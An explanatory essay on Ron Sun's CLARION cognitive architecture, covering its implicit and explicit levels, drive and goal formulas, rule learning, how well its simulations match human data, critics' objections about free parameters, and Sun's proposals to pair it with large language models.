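# Ron Sun's case for building AI agents on human psychology

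## What is a psychologically realistic agent, and how does CLARION work?

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has been developing CLARION, a computer model of the human mind, since the 1990s. His early work, as he describes it on his website, dealt with commonsense reasoning, in which people mix firm rules with loose judgements of similarity. CLARION extends that mixture to action, memory, learning and motivation. Psychologists can use such a model to test theories. Sun also wants engineers to use it as a foundation for AI agents, meaning programs or robots that perceive a situation and act on their own.

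In *Psychologically Realistic Cognitive Agents*, published online in 2012 and in print in 2013, Sun and Sébastien Helie argued that models like CLARION are a good basis for agents wherever an application needs or favours human-like behaviour. Their evidence was that CLARION reproduces many quasi-laws of human thinking, which are regularities that hold widely but have exceptions. An agent is "psychologically realistic" in this sense if its design rests on psychological theory and its behaviour has compared well with human data, including data on the mistakes people make.

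In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun argued that insights from human psychology can make AI systems "more capable, more reliable, and more human-like". In *Potential of full human–machine symbiosis through truly intelligent cognitive systems* (2017), he argued that people could interpret and trust a human-like machine more easily because they already have a working sense of how other people think. But an agent might be easy to understand because it thinks as people do, and still do its job worse than a machine of some other design.

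### Copying results and copying processes

CLARION is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of the mind's lasting structures and processes, meant to cover many tasks. The term comes from building, and in *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures*, Sun compares a house's overall layout, foundations and walls to the mind's main modules, the relations between them and their basic algorithms. These features of the mind stay much the same across tasks and people, while knowledge and parameter settings vary. Sun contrasts this approach with expert systems, which aim for high performance in one narrow field.

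*Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, contrasts the drive to outperform people in much of today's AI with an early goal of the field, behaviour indistinguishable from a human's. A program can produce human-like behaviour in more than one way. In mental arithmetic, for example, a programmer could record how often people get each sum wrong and make a program err at the same rates. That program would copy human results. To copy the human process, it would have to hold digits in a limited working memory and make mistakes because it sometimes lost one. It would then also yield predictions about sums that had not yet been tested on people.

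Sun wants models that explain, step by step, how human performance comes about, in enough detail to run as a program. But experiments mostly record results, such as scores and response times. A close match to these results supports a model of the process but doesn't prove it, since different mechanisms can produce the same scores.

### Implicit and explicit processes

CLARION centres on dual-process theory, the psychological theory that the mind works by two kinds of process. Implicit processes are not directly open to consciousness, as when a native speaker hears that a sentence is wrong before being able to name the rule it breaks. Explicit processes are deliberate and open to consciousness, as when a language student works through a table of verb endings. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction as System 1 and System 2. Sun acknowledges that its details remain controversial.

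CLARION represents implicit processes with neural networks and explicit ones with symbols and rules. In *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, Slusarz and Sun (2001) argued that neural networks fit knowledge people can use but cannot state, because a network spreads its knowledge over many units that generally have no meaning individually. Symbols each have a clear meaning, so they fit knowledge that people can report and manipulate. Slusarz and Sun noted that the fit is imperfect, since indirect methods can recover some of what a network encodes. The model's full name, Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line, reflects this combination of networks and rules, as "connectionist" refers to neural networks.

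Chunks connect the two levels. A chunk is CLARION's symbol for a concept, defined by features and their values. Wilson, Helie and Sun's tutorial slides, *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, give the example of a table, with the features size (large), colour (white) and number of legs (4). The chunk is a single node at the explicit level, and each feature-value pair is a node at the implicit level. Activating the chunk activates its features, so a deliberate thought can set off intuitive processing. Activation also runs upwards from features to chunk, so an intuition can become an explicit thought.

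CLARION divides work more evenly between implicit and explicit processes than some dual-process theories do, in which implicit processes supply a default response and explicit ones occasionally correct it. Two of the principles in *The Non-Action-Centered Subsystem*, by Helie, Wilson and Sun, are that both kinds of process take part in most tasks at once and that the implicit and explicit levels hold overlapping knowledge.

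### The four subsystems

CLARION has four subsystems, each with an explicit and an implicit level.

| Subsystem | What it does | Explicit level | Implicit level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-centred | Chooses physical and mental actions | Rules that pair a condition with an action | Networks that give each possible action a value |
| Non-action-centred | Stores declarative knowledge (facts and concepts) and reasons with it | Rules that link one chunk to another | Networks that associate patterns of features |
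| Motivational | Supplies motives | Goals, such as "find food" | Drives, such as hunger |
| Metacognitive | Monitors and regulates the other three | Rules | Networks, which usually do most of the work |

The action-centred subsystem normally controls the non-action-centred one, so the agent reasons in order to act. It can reason by rules or by similarity. When it reasons by similarity, it can infer one chunk from another if the two share enough features. The metacognitive subsystem sets goals, generates the reward signals the agent learns from, filters inputs, adjusts settings such as learning rates, and can shift the balance between implicit and explicit processing.

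CLARION is usually compared with two older architectures, ACT-R and Soar. According to Sun, Helie and Wilson's tutorial, *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, neither has built-in motivation, ACT-R needs a programmer to write its goals by hand, and Soar needs a large stock of knowledge before it starts. These are the judgements of CLARION's own designers about its rivals at the time. They also acknowledge that ACT-R had detailed modules for perception and movement that CLARION lacked.

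### From drives to a goal

Behaviour in CLARION begins with drives, basic motives that range from hunger to curiosity and fairness. Neural networks compute the strength of each one, roughly according to this formula from Sun:

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to the drive. The deficit is how much the agent lacks what the drive is for or, with social drives, how strongly the agent is naturally inclined that way. The gain scales the product of stimulus and deficit, and the baseline is a constant level of activity.

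If hunger were calculated as stimulus × deficit, a starving agent that saw no food would have no hunger, because the stimulus would be zero. Wilson, Helie and Sun therefore use a different formula for food in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*: 0.95 times the larger of 0.30 × deficit and stimulus × deficit. With a deficit of 1 and no food in sight, hunger has a strength of 0.285, which is enough to start a search.

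Several drives are active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time. For each candidate goal, the metacognitive subsystem adds up the support from all the drives:

goal strength = sum over all drives of (relevance × drive strength)

Relevance measures how well the goal would serve the drive in the current situation. The strongest goal does not win automatically. The agent draws a goal at random, with odds that favour stronger ones, using the Boltzmann distribution:

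probability of goal g = e^(strength of g / τ) ÷ sum over all goals of e^(strength / τ)

The parameter τ, the "temperature", sets how much chance enters into the choice.

To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar building and hears a loud crack overhead. Both of its drives have gain 1 and baseline 0.1. For avoiding danger, the stimulus is 0.8 and the deficit 0.5, so the drive's strength is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. For curiosity, the stimulus is 0.6 and the deficit 0.5, which gives 0.4. If each drive supports only its own goal, with relevance 1, "retreat" has strength 0.5 and "explore" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot retreats with probability 0.73. With the same drives at a temperature of 1, the probability is 0.52.

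By contrast, setting the gain on curiosity to 1.5 raises that drive's strength to 0.55 and makes the robot more likely to explore than to retreat. CLARION accounts for personality differences largely through differences in how strongly the same situation activates each drive. To stop an agent from switching back and forth between goals of similar strength, Wilson and colleagues add a bonus to the goal it already has.

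### One action cycle

Once the agent has a goal, the action-centred subsystem runs through a cycle, which Wilson and colleagues set out as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state *x*, which includes its sensory input, the contents of its working memory and its goal.
2. At the implicit level, a network computes a value Q(*x*, *a*) for every possible action *a*. This is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. The agent draws one action from a Boltzmann distribution over these values.
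3. At the explicit level, the agent finds all the rules whose conditions match *x*. It draws one of them, with odds that favour rules that have often succeeded and are quick to carry out.
4. It selects between the results of the two levels, or combines them.
5. It performs the chosen action and observes the new state *y* and any reward *r*.
6. It updates the network.
7. It updates the rules and starts again.

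CLARION has several methods for the fourth step. In one, the agent picks a level at random, with odds proportional to each level's record of success. If the network has succeeded 60% of the time and the rules 30%, and nothing else affects the choice, the agent uses the network two times out of three. Another method combines the levels. Slusarz and Sun gave an action 1 at the explicit level if a rule favoured it and 0 otherwise, multiplied that by 0.2, and added 0.8 times the network's value. They then drew an action at a temperature of 0.01, which is so low that an action with a lead of 0.1 is chosen practically every time. In some versions, a rule can also block an action to which the network gives a high value.

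CLARION's metacognitive subsystem calculates the reward in the fifth step, because the environment provides only a new state after an action. It bases the reward on how far that state satisfies the current goal, given the active drives. Motivation therefore affects what the agent learns as well as which actions it chooses.

The network then learns by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward. The size of the correction depends on this error:

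error = *r* + γ × (highest Q value available in *y*) − Q(*x*, *a*)

The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The first two terms are the agent's new estimate of the action's value, and the last is its old estimate. If the new estimate is higher, the error is positive and the action's value goes up. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for training neural networks, adjusts the network's connections to correct the error. Because each new estimate includes some of the value of the state that follows, credit for a success gradually reaches the earlier actions that led to it. This takes many repetitions, as it does when people learn by practice.

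### How a skill becomes a rule

Explicit rules can arise from skills the network has acquired. This is bottom-up learning, which Sun regards as a main difference between CLARION and other architectures. When the network chooses an action, the agent compares the error described above with a threshold. If the error exceeds the threshold and no existing rule covers the case, the agent writes a new rule to do *a* in state *x*. When feedback is immediate, the agent can instead check whether the reward alone exceeds a threshold. One success is enough to create a rule, so a rule can appear suddenly even though the skill behind it grew slowly.

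Such a rule is usually too specific. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which a mark appears repeatedly in one of four positions on a screen, and people gradually learn to anticipate the sequence. After 1 2 3 2 3 4, the agent may extract the rule "if the last five positions were 1 2 3 2 3, expect 4". The first position may be irrelevant, so the agent can widen the rule to "anything, then 2 3 2 3", and later to "anything, 2, anything, 2 3".

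To decide when to widen or narrow a rule, the agent counts the rule's successes and failures. It estimates the success rate as (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2). Because of the added constants, a rule with one success and no failures scores two thirds instead of 1. The agent then calculates the "information gain" of one condition over another, the difference between the base-2 logarithms of their success rates.

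Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule has succeeded 7 times and failed once, for a rate of 0.8. The same action, taken in any state, has succeeded 9 times and failed 9 times, for a rate of 0.5. The gain is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68, so the action succeeds more often when the rule's condition is met. If the gain is above a set threshold after a success, the agent looks for versions of the rule that accept one more value of some feature, and adopts the best one if it does at least as well as the original. If the gain is too low after a failure, the agent looks for a version that accepts one value fewer and does better. It deletes a rule that no longer accepts any value of some feature. The agent resets the counts after each revision. It also multiplies all counts by 0.9 at the end of every episode, so older evidence gradually loses weight.

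Knowledge can also move from the explicit level to the network, through top-down learning. A programmer or teacher supplies rules, these guide the agent's actions, and the network learns from the results until the skill no longer depends on the rules. The agent can also make up rules without help from the network and discard those that fail.

CLARION is small by current standards. Its networks have traditionally had just three layers, and Sun (2025) concedes in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* that they cannot hold nearly as much intuition as a person has, and that CLARION cannot converse in natural language. He now proposes to put large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, at the implicit level.

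## How closely does CLARION behave like people?

Sun and his colleagues have run CLARION on many psychology experiments, including ones in which people learn artificial grammars, solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or monitor their own thinking. The quasi-laws in Sun and Helie's 2012 paper cover areas including categorisation, induction, uncertain reasoning and decision-making. The two claimed that CLARION's human-like characteristics go "beyond what other models have been shown capable of".

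*Anatomy of the Mind*, Sun's 2016 book on CLARION, covers three quasi-laws of judgement and choice, according to the contents list at Barnes & Noble. Two are shortcuts people use to judge how likely something is, either by how typical it looks (representativeness) or by how easily examples come to mind (availability). The third is probability matching. If a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30%, people tend to guess left about 70% of the time, even though the best strategy is to guess left every time.

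CLARION can produce probability matching because it chooses its actions by a weighted random draw, but whether it does depends on a setting called temperature. If its network has learned values of 0.7 for guessing left and 0.3 for guessing right, the agent guesses left 70% of the time at a temperature of 0.47, as people do, but 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The result isn't unique to CLARION. Researchers working with ACT-R have also obtained probability matching, along with several other biases.

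### Judging an argument by similarity

In a 1998 study, the psychologist Steven Sloman asked people to compare arguments such as these:

- All flowers are susceptible to thrips, so all roses are susceptible to thrips.
- All plants are susceptible to thrips, so all roses are susceptible to thrips.

Roses are both flowers and plants, so both arguments are valid. Helie and colleagues report that people chose the flower argument as the stronger 82% of the time and gave its conclusion an average likelihood of 0.86. People who reasoned only by rules would have no reason to prefer either argument, and would rate both conclusions as practically certain.

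CLARION explains the preference through the overlap between chunks:

similarity of A to B = features A shares with B ÷ f(number of features in B)

The function f returns slightly more than the number put into it, so similarity never reaches 1. In CLARION, a narrow category has all the features of any broader category that contains it, plus some of its own. Suppose "plant" has 4 features, "flower" 8 and "rose" 10. Ignoring the small correction from f, the similarity of "flower" to "rose" is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and the similarity of "plant" to "rose" is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

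The agent also knows the rules that roses are flowers and roses are plants. It multiplies the result of reasoning by rules by 0.5 and the result of reasoning by similarity by 1.0, weights set by Helie and colleagues, then takes the larger product. With the invented feature counts above, the flower argument gets a strength of 0.8 from similarity, while the plant argument gets 0.5 from the rule.

In the simulation, CLARION preferred the flower argument 83% of the time and gave its conclusion a likelihood of 0.87, very close to the human figures. It matched people less closely on a second comparison, between arguments from plants to flowers and from plants to mosses. People preferred the flower argument 91% of the time and CLARION 82%. The formula gives the flower argument a higher value here only if "plant" covers a larger share of the features of "flower" than of "moss", so the result depends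 on which features the chunks contain.

Sloman also tried reminding people of the rules. The average rating rose to 0.99 when the argument stated that all mosses are plants, and was 0.92 when people first had to judge whether mosses are plants. CLARION's figures were 0.99 and 0.91, but Helie and colleagues got them by raising the weight on rules to 1.0 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Raising the weight makes psychological sense, because a reminder of a rule would make people rely on it more. But a fully active rule with a weight of 0.88 guarantees a rating of at least 0.88, so most of this match comes from the choice of weight.

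### Inheriting a property and cancelling it

People assume that an unfamiliar dog has four legs until they learn that it has three. Early AI programs that reasoned with strict logic had trouble with such exceptions. CLARION handles them with the same formula. Suppose "dog" has 10 features, "Fido" has those 10 and 4 more, and f(10) is 10.2. The similarity of "Fido" to "dog" is 10 ÷ 10.2 = 0.98. The rule "dogs have four legs" passes this similarity on as activation, so the agent concludes with a strength of 0.98 that Fido has four legs.

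If the agent also has the rule "Fido has three legs", this rule applies directly and yields a strength of 1. The specific fact overrides the inherited one because similarity is always slightly less than 1.

The margin is small, however. When CLARION must return a single answer from its reasoning, it draws one at random with the Boltzmann distribution. In a choice between strengths of 1 and 0.98, it would still give the weaker answer, "four legs", 45% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and 12% of the time at 0.01. The derivation by Helie and colleagues proves which conclusion is stronger, but it doesn't establish how often an agent would make the mistake or whether people make it as often.

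The formula also covers guesses from one case to a whole category. If the agent knows only that Fido has three legs, it can infer that dogs in general have three, but only with a strength of about 0.7, because "dog" lacks some of Fido's features. A rule that dogs have four legs overrides the guess. CLARION also draws weaker conclusions when information is missing. If the agent knows that two of a rule's three equally weighted conditions hold, it draws the conclusion with a strength of two thirds, whereas under a strict rule it would draw no conclusion.

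### Running a sugar factory

A stiffer test compares CLARION with people's scores on a task they learn from scratch. In *Insight Without Awareness* (1989), Stanley, Mathews and colleagues had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they chose one of 12 levels of workforce, aiming to bring production to a target. In another version, they tried to bring a simulated person to a target level of friendliness. The same equation, which they did not know, governed both versions:

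output = 2 × input − previous output + random noise

A control group only practised. The "original" group also stopped occasionally to explain to someone else how to do the task. A third group studied examples of correct responses beforehand, and a fourth learned a simple rule, to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. The table shows the average number of on-target responses in ten trials, along with the scores Sun reports for CLARION.

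| Group | Sugar, people | Sugar, CLARION | Person, people | Person, CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.62 |
| Original | 2.57 | 2.77 | 3.75 | 4.01 |
| Memory training | 4.63 | 4.45 | 5.33 | 5.45 |
| Simple rule | 4.00 | 4.80 | 5.91 | 5.65 |

The simple rule is almost perfect, since only noise and rounding can push the output off target. If output is 2 and the target is 6, the halfway level is 4, and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. Yet people who knew the rule hit the target in the sugar factory only four times in ten, so they evidently did not follow it consistently. A good model of people has to reproduce this failure, but this is where CLARION matched people least closely. It scored 4.80 against the human 4.00, and that gap accounts for about 70% of its total squared error.

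CLARION learned the task by practicing in the network, extracting rules from the network, and making up rules and testing them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *The interaction of implicit learning, explicit hypothesis testing learning and implicit-to-explicit knowledge*, studied how these methods work together. With all three, the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between human and model scores) was 0.113. It rose to 1.231 without the testing of made-up rules, and to 0.384 without the extraction of rules from the network. A second pair of results for the reduced versions, 1.016 and 0.285, shows the same pattern.

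The reduced version of CLARION without made-up rules did worse at the task than people. In the person version, for example, it scored 1.95, while people in the original group scored 3.75. The reduced version without extraction mostly did better than people, and it beat the full model in all eight comparisons in the first set of results. Bottom-up learning therefore brought CLARION closer to people in this experiment by making it worse at the task.

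These comparisons are better evidence than the full model's fit alone, because they link the fit to particular parts of the design. But the data are eight averages, and a model with an extra learning method has more freedom to match them.

### Identifying aircraft in a group

The second quantitative test, in Sun and Naveh's *Simulating Organizational Decision-Making Using a Cognitively Realistic Agent Model* (2004), concerns groups. Members of an organisation each see part of the information about an aircraft and must together classify it as friendly, neutral or hostile. The organisation is either a team, whose members vote, or a hierarchy, whose members report to a superior who decides. Information is either "blocked", so that several members see the same items, or "distributed", so that each sees a different combination.

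Earlier researchers had tested people and four kinds of artificial agent on the task. Radar-Soar used the Soar architecture. The other three, the CORP agents, were simpler. Two learned from statistics of past cases, and one followed a fixed procedure. The table gives the average distance from the human scores, then the percentage of correct answers in each condition.

| | Average gap | Team, blocked | Team, distributed | Hierarchy, blocked | Hierarchy, distributed |
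|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 50.0 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 55.0 |
| CLARION | 3.3 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| Radar-Soar | 12.1 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| CORP-P-ELM | 17.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| CORP-ELM | 18.3 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| CORP-SOP | 31.3 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |

CLARION came much closer to people than the other agents did, and its groups, like groups of people, did better with distributed information. CORP-SOP, the agent furthest from people, performed best overall.

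Sun and Naveh gave every CLARION agent the same settings in all four conditions, whereas Helie and colleagues tuned the weight on rules separately for each condition. But the fit still depended on those settings and on when Sun and Naveh measured performance. They took CLARION's scores from the last 1,000 of 4,000 training cycles, and performance changed with training. When they varied the settings, the learning rate, the share of decisions left to the implicit level and the threshold for generalising rules all had significant effects.

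### What a good fit proves

Sun (2025) describes CLARION as extensively validated against psychological data. Ronaldo Vigo, a psychologist at Ohio University, was more doubtful in *Musings on the utility and challenges of cognitive unification* (2018), a review of *Anatomy of the Mind*. His main worry was free parameters, the settings that modellers can adjust to fit the data. With enough of them, many different architectures could fit the same results. He wanted to see simulations fail when they were built on assumptions that contradict CLARION's. He also called for cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to some of the data and test it on the rest.

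The reduced models of the sugar factory partly meet the first of these demands. The simulation of Sloman's study needed a new weight for each condition, which is an example of what Vigo fears.

In the book, Sun replies that CLARION does not have very many free parameters compared with other models. Vigo answers that this misses the point, because CLARION's parameters give it freedom regardless of how much rival models have. In his slides, Sun cites an old joke that a good scientist can draw an elephant with three parameters and tie a knot in its tail with a fourth. He argues that a complex mind needs a complex model, but concedes that a very general model may fit many results without capturing anything deep about the mind. He proposes constraining the model with evidence from several levels, from the biological to the social.

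CLARION's implicit level strengthens this worry, because networks trained by backpropagation can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Their success in matching human data is therefore weak evidence that people learn in the same way. This objection also applies to many other psychological models.

Vigo also examines the psychological "laws" (the quotation marks are Sun's) in Sun's book. Most are loose statements, such as that people are averse to risk. They predict the direction of an effect but not its size, so a model can satisfy them easily. Vigo adds that an architecture will reproduce any law its designers build into it. In the example of Fido's legs, the cancellation follows from the designers' choice of a function f that keeps similarity below 1. On categorisation, Vigo complains that the book omits well-established findings about which concepts people find hard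 to learn.

The experiments themselves may be unsound, and a model that reproduces a chance finding is reproducing an error. Vigo found that the book treated the experimental results as facts, without discussing whether other researchers could repeat them. He cites the Open Science Collaboration, which in 2015 repeated 100 psychology studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of them.

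Finally, Vigo complains that the book leaves the technical details to a later volume, so readers cannot check whether the simulations work as described. This is a criticism of the book more than of CLARION, since Sun and his colleagues had published equations and simulations elsewhere. Vigo discloses that he prefers mathematical theories, including his own theory of how people learn concepts, and says that his concerns apply to all cognitive architectures. He still highly recommends the book for the range of findings it brings together.

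### Are there two kinds of process?

CLARION's realism also depends on dual-process theory. The most common criticism of the theory is that the features supposed to separate the two kinds of process do not occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that psychologists have sorted processes into two types by whether they are conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable, without showing that these properties match up. For example, a skilled typist's keystrokes are intentional and easy to stop, but they are also fast and need little conscious attention. Other critics hold that a single kind of process, working with more or less effort, can explain the same behaviour.

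Defenders concede that many versions of the theory have these faults, but they defend a narrower definition. They define deliberate thinking as requiring working memory, unlike intuitive thinking, and treat differences in speed and consciousness as typical but not essential. Their evidence includes experiments in which people give intuitive answers more often when they must hold something else in memory.

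This defence does not fit CLARION well, because Sun separates the levels by whether a process is accessible to consciousness, and both levels can use the contents of working memory. However, CLARION does not require the strict division of labour that critics often attack, since both levels take part in most tasks.

In *A Call for Unification of Dual- and Single-Process Accounts in Cognitive Models*, Larue and Juvina (2016) compared CLARION with ACT-R, which they treat as a single-process account. They proposed a model of intuition that combines the two approaches within ACT-R, and added "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one. If their approach works, an architecture can account for both intuition and deliberation without separate implicit and explicit levels in every subsystem.

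### Training a language model on human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues took a different route to human-like behaviour in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices.

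Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure. This was a harder test of prediction than CLARION's sugar factory test, where the target was eight group averages. But each specialised model covered a narrow kind of task, so the comparison does not show how Centaur would do against a whole architecture like CLARION.

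Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people manage about seven. Centaur had matched human choices without having the memory limit that helps to explain them. CLARION, by contrast, proposes specific processes that produce a result, and researchers can remove one of its learning methods to see whether the model then fits human behaviour less well.

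Binz and colleagues see prediction as a way to find explanations. In one experiment on choosing between products, they looked for decisions that Centaur predicted well and a simple, readable model did not. They used these decisions to find what the simple model was missing, then revised it to combine two rules of thumb. The revised model predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur.

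## Does copying human cognition make an agent more capable?

On the aircraft task, CLARION matched people most closely, but simpler agents scored higher than both CLARION and people. A good fit to human data therefore can't show whether human-like design makes AI more capable. Sun argues separately that it does.

Sun calls the human mind "the best intelligent system around" and argues that engineers who want general intelligence should work out how it operates and copy the design. They should copy a whole architecture because the mind's strength is its breadth. People use the same system to remember, reason, plan and act, whereas a program built for one skill is of little use outside it. Implicit and explicit knowledge should also achieve more together than either could alone, an effect Slusarz and Sun call synergy. Motives give the agent goals. Without them, it would act haphazardly or fall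 back on fixed reflexes. A programmer could train it with outside feedback instead, but Sun asks where an agent in the natural world would get that feedback.

Sun holds that systems with human-level performance should draw on psychology "almost by necessity". A human-like agent that performs well supports only the much weaker claim that psychology is one useful source of ideas. Supporting Sun's claim requires comparisons in which agents of other designs do worse on the same task with similar resources.

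### Do two levels work better than one?

Results from the sugar factory task give some support for synergy. When Slusarz and Sun made CLARION quicker to discard weak rules and try new ones, it reproduced the benefit that people got from explaining the task. CLARION also did worse without the rules it made up itself, but mostly better without those it extracted from its network, so not every exchange between the levels helps.

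Deliberate thought can also make people perform worse. Slusarz and Sun simulated a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, in which people tried to keep a simulated person "very friendly". The simulated person reacted to the participant's latest action in an easy version and to the one before it in a hard version. After 20 trials, Berry and Broadbent told some participants to search for the underlying rule. Over the next 20 trials, the searchers did better than the control group in the easy version but worse in the hard one. Once the researchers told them which of their actions mattered, they did better in both.

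Explicit thinking, then, improves performance when the thinker has a correct rule or can find one. An engineer who adds an explicit level to an agent can't count on better performance unless the knowledge in that level is good.

### Crossing a minefield

Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, tested CLARION on a harder skill. People steered a simulated submarine through 60 mines to a target, using seven sonar readings, the target's direction and distance, and a fuel gauge. They had 200 steps before the fuel ran out. Each episode had a new random layout of mines, so nobody could memorise a route. Standard training was 100 episodes a day for five days.

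Other groups trained in ways meant to strengthen or weaken explicit thinking:

- Some people had to listen for words of a certain category while steering. This distraction lowered their success rate.
- Others watched replays of a few episodes and described what they had been thinking. This raised their success rate.
- A further group had to do so for 15 of their 25 episodes. They succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 33% for people who verbalised less. Without one person who reached 60%, the group's rate was about 3%.

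Sun and colleagues compared ten people with ten runs of CLARION in each experiment. CLARION showed the same effects as the people, and under three of the training conditions its learning curves correlated with theirs at between 0.82 and 0.91. To get these results, the researchers adjusted how readily CLARION learned rules. They simulated distraction by making rules much harder to learn, verbalising by making them easier to learn, and excessive verbalising by making them easier still. The simulation offers one possible explanation of the human results, which is that learning too few or too many rules hurts performance. It doesn't show how much CLARION gains from having two levels, because the researchers compared it with people and not with a one-level agent.

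Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Devika Subramanian of Rice University used the same simulator with 25 mines, and they did try to build the best possible agent. *A Cognitive Model of Learning to Navigate* reports that their controller succeeded every time. They gave it a simple plan to avoid mines when any were close and otherwise head for the target. They also reduced each sensor reading to one of three values, which left only 729 possible situations. Reinforcement learning then found the distance at which to switch between the two aims. An agent that had to learn from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each episode, never achieved a success rate above 3%, after more than 10,000 episodes.

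The seven people Gordon and Subramanian studied used the same plan. This is good evidence for a modest version of Sun's view, since a strategy found in people made an almost unlearnable task easy. But Gordon and Subramanian designed the controller without regard to the limits of human learning, and built a separate model to imitate people. The winning agent shared a strategy with people but did not need a copy of the human mind. The strategy may simply suit the task, in which case an engineer could find it without studying people.

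### Completing a pattern

Raven's Matrices, a family of tests, come closer to testing general intelligence. Each problem shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. The patterns are new to the test-taker, so memorised facts help little.

Many programs for such problems work by analogy, breaking each figure into parts and matching the parts of one figure to those of another. In *Similarity-Based Reasoning, Raven's Matrices, and General Intelligence*, Mekik, Sun and Dai (2018) replaced this matching with the kind of similarity that CLARION uses in everyday reasoning. Their model describes figures by a set of features, some of which are relations, and then uses relative entropy to measure how similar each possible answer is to the source. Relative entropy is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.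 The result matters for Sun's case because the model solves the problems with a general-purpose ability rather than a method invented for the test.

Ragni and Neubert tested a human-like agent, built on the rival architecture ACT-R, on 72 problems modelled on two of the Raven's tests, and it solved 66. They distinguish between solving such problems as people do and solving them as well as possible. The result shows that the human-like approach can work, but a program designed to solve the problems as well as possible might score as high or higher.

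### Language models as intuition

These tasks cover far fewer kinds of problems than people now give to large language models (LLMs). In January 2024, Sun proposed combining the two technologies. He argued that LLMs roughly correspond to human intuition and instinct. People develop intuition through repeated experience, absorbing statistical patterns they may never notice, and training on text does something similar on a vast scale. An LLM also produces its answer word by word without weighing every alternative, much as people do when they think aloud.

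In a later paper, *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2025), Sun cites experiments in which LLMs responded like people. In a test of predicting another person's false belief, an LLM was right 74.5% of the time and people were right 82.7% of the time. In another experiment, an LLM trained only on text judged how similar colours were, and its judgements correlated with human judgements at between 0.6 and 0.9. These experiments compare answers, so they provide little evidence about whether LLMs and people use the same process to reach them.

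Sun thought the LLMs of the time lacked most of what CLARION has outside its implicit level. They could not reason reliably by explicit rules. They had no episodic memory (a record of particular past events) and little working memory. They had no motives of their own, and they did not monitor and regulate their own thinking.

Sun's solution puts LLMs at the implicit level of every subsystem and symbolic rules at the explicit level. The explicit level prompts the LLM and can then check the answer against stored knowledge, correct it, or replace it with its own conclusion. It can also send a calculation to a mathematical tool instead of relying on the LLM's guess. Sun compares the exchange to an inner dialogue in which conscious thought consults intuition. He expects this design to be more flexible than further training because an agent can adopt a new rule at once.

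He illustrated the idea with the puzzle of how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. This is impossible on flat ground. A square, for example, fails because its diagonals are about 1.41 times as long as its sides. The solution is to plant three trees in an equilateral triangle and the fourth on a mound in the middle, forming a tetrahedron. If the sides are 10 metres long, the mound must be about 8.2 metres high.

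Sun gave the puzzle to an LLM, with the hint that it should assume three dimensions, and it failed. When he added that the task had a simple solution and asked for it in under 30 words, the LLM answered correctly. Sun took this to show that symbolic processes are important for guiding LLMs. The evidence is weak because he reports only one puzzle and one LLM, and he wrote the prompt himself, so CLARION played no part in the success. LLMs' answers also vary between attempts, so a second try with the original wording might have worked too.

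### The 2025 design

Sun worked the proposal out in much more detail in September 2025. In one of his examples, a person in an unfamiliar house asks an agent for a knife. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. The action-centred subsystem looks for a rule that covers the request and finds none. It prompts its LLM, which suggests thinking the matter over.
2. The request and the current situation pass through working memory to the non-action-centred subsystem, which does the reasoning.
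3. The explicit level there has no relevant facts either. The LLM knows nothing about this house but a great deal about houses in general, and it suggests the kitchen.
4. The suggestion goes back to the action-centred subsystem, and the agent sets off. It repeats the process in the kitchen to narrow the search.
5. When the agent hands over the knife, it receives an internal reward for satisfying drives such as achievement.
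6. The reward adjusts the LLM that chooses actions. The agent may also extract an explicit rule for next time.

If an attempt fails, the metacognitive subsystem asks another LLM what went wrong and passes the reflection on to the next attempt. The second example returns to the trees, and this time the agent prompts its LLM to try several methods, such as analogy and dividing the problem into parts. It then combines the results and starts again if they are not good enough.

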